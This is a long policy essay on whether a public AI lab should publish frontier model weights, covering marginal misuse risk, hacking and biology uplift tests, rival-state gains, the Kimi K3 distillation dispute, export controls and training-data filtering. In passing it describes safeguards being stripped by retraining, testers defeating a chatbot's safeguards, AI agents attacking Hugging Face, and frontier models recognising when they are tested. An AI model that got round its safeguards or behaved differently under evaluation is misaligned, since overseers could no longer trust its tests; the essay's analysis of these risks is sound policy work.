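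Open weights would probably help foreign researchers, since a state lab worried about espionage would have an obvious reason to check the nationality of anyone requesting access. Even allies can lose access, as Britain's AI Security Institute did for a time in 2026. The teams in Bonn and Jerusalem studied American and Chinese models without asking either government. A country deciding whether to rely on another state's model would particularly want its own experts to examine it.

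Vetted access also suits people who know in advance what they want to test. Xiao and Aranguri found the fault in OLMo 2 without looking for it, and would have had trouble describing it in an application. A lab could let approved researchers explore freely, which would preserve some of this work. But many unplanned questions come from people who have just had an idea and have a few dollars to test it, and few of them would apply for access and wait for an answer.

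## How much would a release add to the danger from criminals and terrorists?

People who want to break into a hospital's computers or start an epidemic already have search engines, hacking tools and other developers' open models. Before publishing its weights, a lab therefore needs to estimate the marginal risk, which is the danger its model would add to what these people can already do. It should estimate this for the model without safeguards, since people who have the weights can usually remove the safeguards cheaply.

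### Counting only the added danger

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step procedure for assessing marginal risk, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. The first step is to pick one specific misuse, such as email scams, and describe who would attempt it and with what resources. The second and third are to find out how much of this harm already happens without open models, and how well existing defences such as spam filters limit it. The fourth is to look for evidence that open models make the harm worse than existing tools or closed models do. The last two are to assess how easily defences could adapt, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

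Kapoor and colleagues worked through two examples. They rated the marginal risk as low for software that automatically finds security holes. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use them too, and in early 2024 the team knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in automating this work with open models. The team found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but open image models let someone with no skill make them of a particular person, on a laptop or even a phone. There were already real victims, and few good defences.

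Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven published analyses of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete, including the discussion of hacking in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They added that an incomplete analysis may still be correct. By itself, though, it can't show whether open models add to the danger.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took the same approach in its July 2024 review. Because the evidence was thin, it advised the government to keep collecting more and be ready to act on it. There is far more evidence now, but Tse and colleagues say most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what people already have. They add that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because people keep retraining a model after its release.

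Kapoor and colleagues gave hacking a low rating on the assumption that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools for finding security holes. That assumption may no longer hold. If a public lab published a frontier model, defenders and attackers would get it on the same day.

Marginal risk also has a weakness as a rule for deciding what to publish. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases could each add a little danger and together add a lot. A public lab that compared its model only with the latest open one could publish almost anything, if some company had already released one nearly as dangerous. Still, the lab can't undo other people's releases by withholding its own, so its assessment has to start from the models already available.

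### How far open models trail closed ones

The best existing open model is therefore the most important comparison. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch measures the lag with an index that combines many tests of general ability, on which the gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

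For hacking, the lag seems to be slightly longer. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The newest estimate is from October 2026, when GLM-5.2's successor led the open models on the hacking index in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

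| Date of estimate | Source | Ability | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The two hacking estimates come from different tests and their ranges overlap, so they don't show that the gap has widened since July. All four estimates compare launched models, and closed developers may have stronger ones that they haven't launched yet.

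The lag between the best closed models and open ones gives a rough estimate of how much danger a release would add. Suppose open models trail by six months, and the lab finishes a model that is as good at hacking as the best closed ones. If the lab releases it immediately, criminals get that ability about six months earlier than they otherwise would. If the lab waits six months, the release adds little danger.

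This could underestimate the danger, because the lag describes past releases. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. If open models took two years to match them, or their developers stopped publishing weights, the lab would have given criminals the ability much more than six months early.

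Other developers could also learn from the lab's model, so the next dangerous open model would arrive sooner. Filters on closed models may be slowing these developers down now. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does much better on general tests than on hacking. The American science adviser has accused Moonshot of training it on the answers of one of Anthropic's models. If he is right, Kimi K3 may be weak at hacking because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, which would have kept answers to them out of the training data. A downloaded frontier model would have no such filters.

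### What the hacking tests found

AISI's main test of a whole attack is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to one part of the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out in June 2026. GLM-5.2 got to about step 11.

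Kimi K3 overtook it a month later. AISI and CAISI tested the new model together in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the most reliable of them completed the attack in six or seven of ten.

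The gap was wider in a test of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security hole. The testers gave each model 41 known holes in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is running code of the attacker's choosing on the target, because the attacker can then take control. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the leading American models managed it for 20 holes on average. The security company Irregular saw a similar pattern in its own tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks but had no verified successes on the hardest set of challenges.

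The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results show roughly what someone could do with a downloaded copy. This makes the comparison a fair guide to what a frontier release would have added in the summer of 2026. Criminals could already get a model that completed the simulated attack about one time in ten, and the release would have given them one that completed it more than half the time.

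A one-in-ten success rate is more useful to an attacker than it sounds, because attempts are cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the two Anthropic models it used for comparison. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

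1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%

But with only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Failed attempts would also have consequences on a real network, whereas The Last Ones has no human defenders or security software and doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms. Its designers deliberately left a route to the end. AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, once someone tells it to and gives it a way in.

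These tests measure what a model can do, but the amount of crime depends on who uses it. A ransomware gang could easily afford to rent hardware that can run a very large model, at an illustrative price of about $48 an hour. Most lone amateurs would need a hosting company, which could watch for abuse. Skilled attackers may already get some help from closed models by defeating their safeguards, as AISI's staff did with OpenAI's chatbot in about six hours. For those attackers, a release would mainly remove the risk of being noticed and cut off.

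### What the biology tests found

Biology matters more than hacking in this debate because a single success could kill so many people, but the evidence is weaker. In 2023, Gopal and colleagues had volunteers ask Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain the 1918 pandemic flu virus. The original model usually refused. A version with its safeguards removed gave some of the volunteers nearly all the key information. The exercise became a widely cited argument against open weights, but it had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it couldn't show what the model had added. Kapoor and colleagues objected that such information was already on the internet, and cited two other early studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding it.

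Information is also only part of what a bioterrorist needs. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks. The tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. No one taught either group how to do the work.

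The trial's main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that chatbots helped beginners finish the whole sequence.

The study by Hong and colleagues was unlikely to detect a moderate effect, though, because so few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with chatbots and 19% without. At the actual rates, the study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

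Other results from the trial suggest that the chatbots helped a little. In the cell culture task, 69% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate stages. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the chatbots hindered people slightly, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

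The trial gives both sides only limited evidence about a frontier release, because it tested older models. The chatbots were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the separate filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. In that respect they resembled downloaded models, although nobody had retrained them for the work. The most recent OpenAI model in the trial was GPT-5, which scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's general index. Kimi K2.6, which anyone has been able to download since April 2026, scores 151.6. If the two are also about equal in biology, which the index can't show, the trial measured help that people can now get from existing open weights. A public lab's frontier model would add whatever has improved since then, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

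Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The beginners in their study often couldn't tell when a chatbot was wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any chatbot. Someone with scientific training would catch more of the mistakes and might gain more from the same model. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain without attracting attention.

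Anthropic's assessment of a newer model also suggests that trained people are the greater worry. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, the company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it did not say how much a small group with little money would gain. But it assessed the model without safeguards, which is the version that matters for a release.

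Even a small effect could matter when the possible harm is so large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people, and that a release multiplies that chance by 1.4:

0.4 × (1 ÷ 10,000) × 10,000,000 = 400 expected deaths a year

Nobody knows the real numbers, and help with laboratory tasks doesn't necessarily lead to successful attacks. But a release could cause this much expected harm even if a trial of 153 people found no statistically significant effect.

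### Does openness help defenders more?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that publishing the weights of a model able to create weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible. On 24 July 2026, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and 22 other organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026). They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but oppose "premature restrictions" on them. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that many teams working with open models will find and fix more security holes than a few companies would.

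Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists more than 270 organisations that had signed by 3 August, including Google and OpenAI. Less than two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Axios pointed out that companies with closed models stand to benefit if governments scrutinise open ones. Many of the signatories have the opposite interest, because they publish open models, host them or sell the chips that run them.

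A public lab could accept both the letter and *Superintelligence Strategy*. The letter defends open models in general but doesn't claim that every developer should publish every model. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects to publishing models with catastrophic abilities, which most open models don't have. In practice, the two disagree about how much evidence of danger should stop a release. The letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but a lab that waited for such harms before restricting a model would already have published it.

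The defender argument has some support in cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off an attack by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026. The attack came from a closed company's models, which supports the letter's point that closed systems aren't automatically safe. Closed services can also hinder defenders. As Kapoor and colleagues note, a company has difficulty telling a criminal looking for security holes from an engineer who wants to fix them, so a cautious filter will block some engineers. An organisation that is unwilling to send confidential records of an attack to an outside company can run an open model on its own machines.

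However, having the same model doesn't put attackers and defenders on equal terms if one side has to move faster. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an experiment with Firefox, a browser whose code is public. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker can study the fix to find the hole. Using the open-weight GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's researchers turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. The developers had already found these holes and written the fixes, so a better model for finding holes wouldn't have protected their users. They would have needed to deliver the updates sooner. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was one of the letter's first signatories.

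The letter's call for models of "comparable" ability also overlooks an advantage that defenders have now. As long as open models trail closed ones, a defender who pays for a closed model has a better tool than a criminal who relies on an open one. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. A public lab that published a frontier model would end that advantage for everything the model could do. The lab could still give the model early to defenders who can't use closed services, and publish it later or not at all.

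The defender argument is much weaker in biology, which the letter doesn't mention. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries in a reply posted for Anthropic that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up covid vaccines. An open model might help scientists design a vaccine sooner, but they would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to people, whereas software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day.

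Amodei says he has never wanted a ban on open weights, and calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wants governments to require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and thinks we should judge from those tests whether open models are riskier. His proposal would also apply to the closed models his own company sells. But tests may underestimate how dangerous a public lab's model is. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and a model that passes on release day may become more dangerous when people connect it to better tools.

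### Waiting for a small disaster

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander makes a case for tolerating open models until something goes wrong. He argues that governments rarely prepare for threats but react strongly once hit, so early action is worth its political downsides only if the first serious harm would come too late to serve as a warning. He doesn't think this is true of criminal hacking. He expects attacks to do billions of dollars of damage, and governments to restrict open models long before the internet collapses.

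He is more worried about bioterrorism, but thinks a warning is likely there too. Most bioterrorists have been incompetent, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that an attack that killed even two people with AI's help would cause a panic. He concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one during the short period when AI is only slightly helpful. The first warning could then be a catastrophe. But he thinks it more likely that AI will also make attacks more frequent, and that hacking alone will alarm governments in time.

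Alexander was asking whether campaigners should use their political capital to seek a ban, and his argument is more persuasive on that question than on whether a particular lab should publish a particular model. A government that reacted to a first attack could forbid later releases, but it couldn't recall the copies people already had. If the lab's model were more capable than every other open model at the time, those copies would be the most dangerous open models in circulation.

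## What would a rival state gain from a release?

Very few criminals could train a large AI model, but some rival states already do. How much a release would help such a state depends on what it can build on its own and how much of the lab's work the weights contain.

### What the weights give away

A state that downloads the weights gets a working model. If it has its own chips, it can run the model where the lab can't see, and train it further on intelligence reports or police files. The release also has to include the network's architecture, meaning the number and type of layers and how they connect, because nobody could run the model without it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a release like this makes much of a developer's intellectual property public, though not its training data or code. The rival's engineers also wouldn't learn about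 the failed experiments that led to the model.

The weights would help them train other models too. They could simply continue training the lab's model, or they could distil it into one of their own design. A company that distils a hosted model usually sees only the text of its answers. Someone with the weights also sees the output probabilities. Suppose the model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 7%. The text shows only the word it chose, while the probabilities also show which mistake was most tempting. Engineers adjust the new model to make this number as small as possible:

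loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Here *p(w)* is the probability the original model gives to a word *w*, *q(w)* is the probability the new model gives it, and the sum covers every word. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Engineers who have only the text must set *p* to 1 for the word that appears and to 0 for all the others, so the new model learns less from each example.

A release could also help a rival attack the home state. If ministries and hospitals used the lab's model, foreign intelligence officers could practise on an identical copy until they found inputs that reliably made it leak information or misread a document. This would be a good reason not to run government services on the same model the lab publishes.

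### How much different states would gain

China has its own frontier developers, but they are short of chips. ChinaTalk cites estimates that, as of 20 October 2026, the most heavily trained Chinese models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. If a public lab published a model trained with 10²⁶, China would get the product of five times as much computing:

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10²⁵) = 5

If the lab released a model better than China's own, Chinese companies could use their chips to improve it instead of catching up with it. The head start would be short, because they trail the leaders by only months. But China is the rival best able to turn those months into a lasting advantage, since it has the engineers to build on the model. If the model were no better than theirs, Chinese companies would gain little beyond some ideas about architecture.

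A state with large data centres but no company able to train a leading model might gain a model years ahead of anything its own engineers could make. But it can already download strong Chinese models, so the release would help only to the extent that the lab's model is better than those. The state also couldn't produce a successor, because the weights don't include the training data or method, and it would have to wait for someone else's next release.

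A state with neither chips nor developers could rent the hardware. At the illustrative price used earlier, three servers able to run a very large model would cost about $420,000 a year, which almost any government can afford. Reputable hosting companies would refuse a state under sanctions, so it might have to smuggle chips or rent them through a front company. A few servers could support a hacking campaign but couldn't supply AI to a whole army or economy. The state would gain about as much as a rich criminal gang would, except that its hackers wouldn't have to fear arrest at home.

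### The Chinese army and Llama

Chinese military researchers have adapted American open weights before. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, described a June 2024 paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They further trained a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, which was meant to gather intelligence and answer questions for commanders. In another paper, two researchers at AVIC, a Chinese aviation company, described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics.

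Meta's licence prohibited military use and espionage. The company told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it had little means of enforcing the ban. International rules don't make up for this. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) criticises the bodies discussing global AI governance for paying little attention to military uses of open models.

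The case shows that armies will try open models, but it is poor evidence that they benefit much. ChatBIT's makers wrote that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured this or whether anyone was using it. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, called 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. She had an interest in playing the story down, but so little extra training probably taught the model more about military vocabulary than about strategy. Llama 2 was also well behind the frontier. By 2026 the best open models were Chinese, so the same researchers would have had little reason to start from an American one unless a public lab released a better model.

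### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's closed Fable model to develop Kimi K3. According to NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*, he said the company had built an internal platform that switched between different ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called this kind of distillation "industrial espionage" that helps hostile armies and intelligence services (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

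Kratsios didn't publish his evidence, but there were some public clues. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. It also describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found that K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. Fortune (2026) reported that in February Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million of these to Moonshot.

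Moonshot hadn't replied to Kratsios when NDTV reported the story, and Beijing had called similar earlier accusations groundless. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside researchers defended the company by pointing to the lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, before Fable 5 was available.

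That is a weak source, but the public dates give it some support. Fable 5 came out days before 12 June, when Anthropic had to switch it off. It returned on 1 July, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. The public version had been available for about three weeks before then, which might be long enough to refine a model but not to train one from scratch. K3 could have learned to call itself Claude from older Claude models, or from Claude's answers copied online. Moonshot may well have distilled some Claude model even if Kratsios was wrong about Fable.

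If Kratsios was right, a rival went to great trouble to collect something that an open-weight release would have given it for nothing. Assume that each of the 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, or 16 billion in all. The American supercomputer Aurora handled about 670,000 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model, and at that speed the same amount of text would take:

16,000,000,000 ÷ 670,000 ≈ 24,000 seconds, or less than seven hours

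A released frontier model would probably run more slowly, but nobody would need thousands of fake accounts to use it. If the accusation is true, it also means that hosting a model doesn't fully protect its abilities, because a rival can learn from its answers. If Kratsios was wrong, a Chinese company came within months of the American leaders by its own efforts, and a release would have saved it less time.

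### Export controls on weights

American export rules require a Commerce Department licence to send certain sensitive goods, software or technical information abroad. They generally don't cover information or software already published without restrictions on who may pass it on.

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the rules to weights. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the new control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and the government would presume against granting one unless the country was on a favoured list. The rule also covered weights that foreigners had trained on chips subject to American export law. It exempted published weights, so a European public lab using such chips could apparently have released its model to everyone without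 a licence, but might have needed one to send it privately to a single trusted partner.

The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computing than the most heavily trained open model. If a public lab had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, every company's closed models below that level would have become exempt. The drafters presumably saw no point in guarding weights weaker than those a rival could download, but computing is only a rough measure of ability, and a closed model trained with less of it could still be more dangerous than the open one.

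Commerce believed that no existing model had reached the rule's threshold, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule, effective 19 November 2026, formally repealed the old one, including its control on weights.

By then the government had found another way to restrict a model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the letter to an Amazon researcher's report of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check every user's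 nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Two weeks later, a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

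The directive's legal basis is doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the export rules if no code or technology was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the directive.

### Why these controls fail after publication

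The Commerce Department's letter took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models and could turn them off. Anthropic couldn't have turned off copies that people abroad had already downloaded. Just Security argues that controlling open models in advance wouldn't work well either, because developers would have to check each user's identity, which would end open access without doing much to reduce the danger from abroad.

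Khawam argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, and chips are the obvious one. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies remote use of more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them:

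12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The hypothetical 2.8-trillion-weight model described earlier would run on 24 chips. Chip controls can slow a rival that wants to train its own models or serve millions of users, but they would do little to stop a small unit from running a downloaded model.

It is unclear whether American export controls would apply to a government lab. If a contractor ran the lab, as contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, the contractor would probably need licences like any other company, but the question seems unsettled for a lab staffed by civil servants. The question matters less than it would for a company, because the government that issues the licences would also own the lab and could approve or forbid a release itself.

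Export law is more likely to interfere with structured access. A safety lab would want foreign scientists on its staff and among its outside testers, and a letter like the one Anthropic received would immediately shut them out. The government never published the June directive in the Federal Register, its official journal. A public lab's founding law could specify who may restrict foreign researchers and require whoever does so to give public reasons.

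A release would give the model to every state and every criminal at once, whereas a theft would give it to one capable state, which might hide it from others to protect its advantage. The thief would also have to spend time and money, and might fail. Some people object that a rival will steal the weights anyway, so withholding them only keeps them from honest users. This objection is serious if the lab's security is poor, but a lab that expects a theft has more reason to improve its security, or to postpone training the model, than to publish the weights.

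### Influence through open models

Withholding weights would also lose America users abroad, because countries that can't train their own models will use somebody else's. Just Security argues in a different article that most governments, universities and startups will adapt open models to their own languages and laws. If America stopped publishing open models, these users would turn to Chinese ones, and China might not slow down at all. The June directive gave them another reason to switch. National Law Review reports that President Macron of France, at a summit attended by President Trump, warned of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight.

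Chinese models already fill much of this role. In mid-2026 they handled about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads and formed the base of about 40% of new adapted models on Hugging Face. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, so the 61% figure is weak evidence of what the public uses, but developers decide which models go into other products.

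It is less clear how much power this gives China. Users can keep a model they have downloaded whatever Beijing later decides, which is part of the appeal. But the model still reflects its developer's choices, including its answers about Taiwan and which languages it handles well. The Manhattan Institute worries about Beijing's content rules, and cites tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. Users can retrain a model to remove faults they know about, but many won't look for them. Familiarity also brings customers, since a company that has built its product on Qwen may later pay Alibaba to host the next version.

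China may weaken its own position in this market. In October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring licences to export core technology, including weights, for models above certain thresholds, one of which is two trillion weights. The effect could be small, because the Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt and that open-source exports could get automatic licences. But according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the government finishes the rules. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the uncertainty this creates for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen.

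Washington could also reduce the supply of Chinese models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table" in the dispute over them. If Washington imposed sanctions, foreign developers would have more use for an alternative that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed likely to withdraw.

This is a good reason to publish competitive open models, but they don't have to be frontier models from a safety lab. Most adopters need a cheap model that works in their language, runs on their hardware and will be followed by newer versions. One of the most downloaded Llama models has only 8 billion weights. Companies could supply such models, and so could public projects like Apertus, whose staff can concentrate on users. A safety lab that tried to compete would have to keep improving a product, which would take money and engineers away from its research.

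A leading model does attract attention that a small one can't. Demand for K3 was so high after its launch that Moonshot ran short of computing power and had to stop accepting new users. If the home state's companies refused to publish anything near the frontier, the public lab might be the only one able to offer an alternative. Even then, it would only need to match or slightly beat the best open model to win users. Publishing a much stronger model would give rivals more without necessarily attracting many more users.

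### Sharing safety methods but not capability

A government may want its rivals to have some of the lab's work. If a Chinese company lost control of a powerful AI system, Americans and Europeans could be among the victims, so they would benefit if the company knew how to prevent it. The Chinese government seems to recognise some of the same dangers. A commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in The Straits Times defended the proposed export controls partly as a way to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

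Publishing weights is a poor way to share safety methods. A rival that downloaded the model would get all of its ability and its safe behaviour, but not the data and procedures that produced that behaviour, so it couldn't easily apply the lab's method to its own models. A paper describing the method, with code and examples on a small model, would be much more useful for sharing it and would give away much less capability.

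The lab can share some safety work without giving a rival much capability. A rival can use a technique for finding mislabelled training examples, such as the one that exposed the fault in OLMo 2, without a copy of anyone's frontier model. The same is true of many methods for monitoring a model's internal activity or checking whether it behaves differently during tests. The lab could also warn other developers about a dangerous failure in its own model and describe the circumstances, as airlines do with faults in aircraft.

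Other safety work would also help a rival compete. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer, but also more useful to an army. A detailed test for biological danger helps cautious developers check their models, but malicious developers can use it to learn which capabilities to build. Even a method with no direct military use might let a rival deploy powerful systems sooner, because its leaders would trust them more. The lab would have to judge each result separately, and it would sometimes share a method that helped the rival compete because the protection against accidents mattered more.

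The rival may also refuse to believe that a method works. Results on small models don't always hold for large ones, and a government that suspects a trick will want to see the method work on a frontier model. The lab could let the rival's scientists run agreed tests on its hosted model while lab staff watched. The scientists would still learn something about what the model can do, so the lab might limit them to a narrow set of questions or ask for the same access to the rival's model.

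## Can a public lab train a model that is safe to release?

Criminals and rival states would gain much less from a release if the model stayed harmless no matter who held it. Ordinary safety training can't achieve this. Researchers have had more success keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it.

### Why safeguards come off

Post-training teaches a model to decline some requests, but the knowledge it picked up in pre-training stays in the weights, and a little retraining makes it available again. Tamper resistance is how well safeguards survive such retraining.

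Some post-training methods go further than refusals and try to erase particular knowledge or scramble the model's processing of a subject. They haven't proved durable either. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers could consistently undo such methods within several hundred steps of further training. A step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. Tse and colleagues cite a case where training on as few as ten unrelated examples was enough. A hospital that adapted the model to its own paperwork might therefore remove the protection by accident.

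Most users don't need to do the retraining themselves, because somebody else has usually done it and uploaded the result. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report thousands of "uncensored" versions of advanced open models on Hugging Face. Tse and colleagues also point to evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models, so refusals are least reassuring in the largest ones.

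### Leaving the material out

O'Brien and colleagues, who include staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether a model that had never read about a dangerous subject would be harder to make harmful. They used a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and the history of bioweapons. The answers are fairly harmless, but they stand in for knowledge a bioterrorist would want.

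Their filter has two stages. Software first searches every training document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on these subjects. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need a second check and went straight into the training data. A small language model, which the team had trained on labelled examples, then scores how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter removes those above a set score. Because the second stage handles so few documents, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged.

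The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models scored far lower on a test of the unwanted biology than an otherwise identical unfiltered one. On a harder version of the test, which didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team saw no loss of ability in 53 other school and university subjects, or in common sense and reading comprehension.

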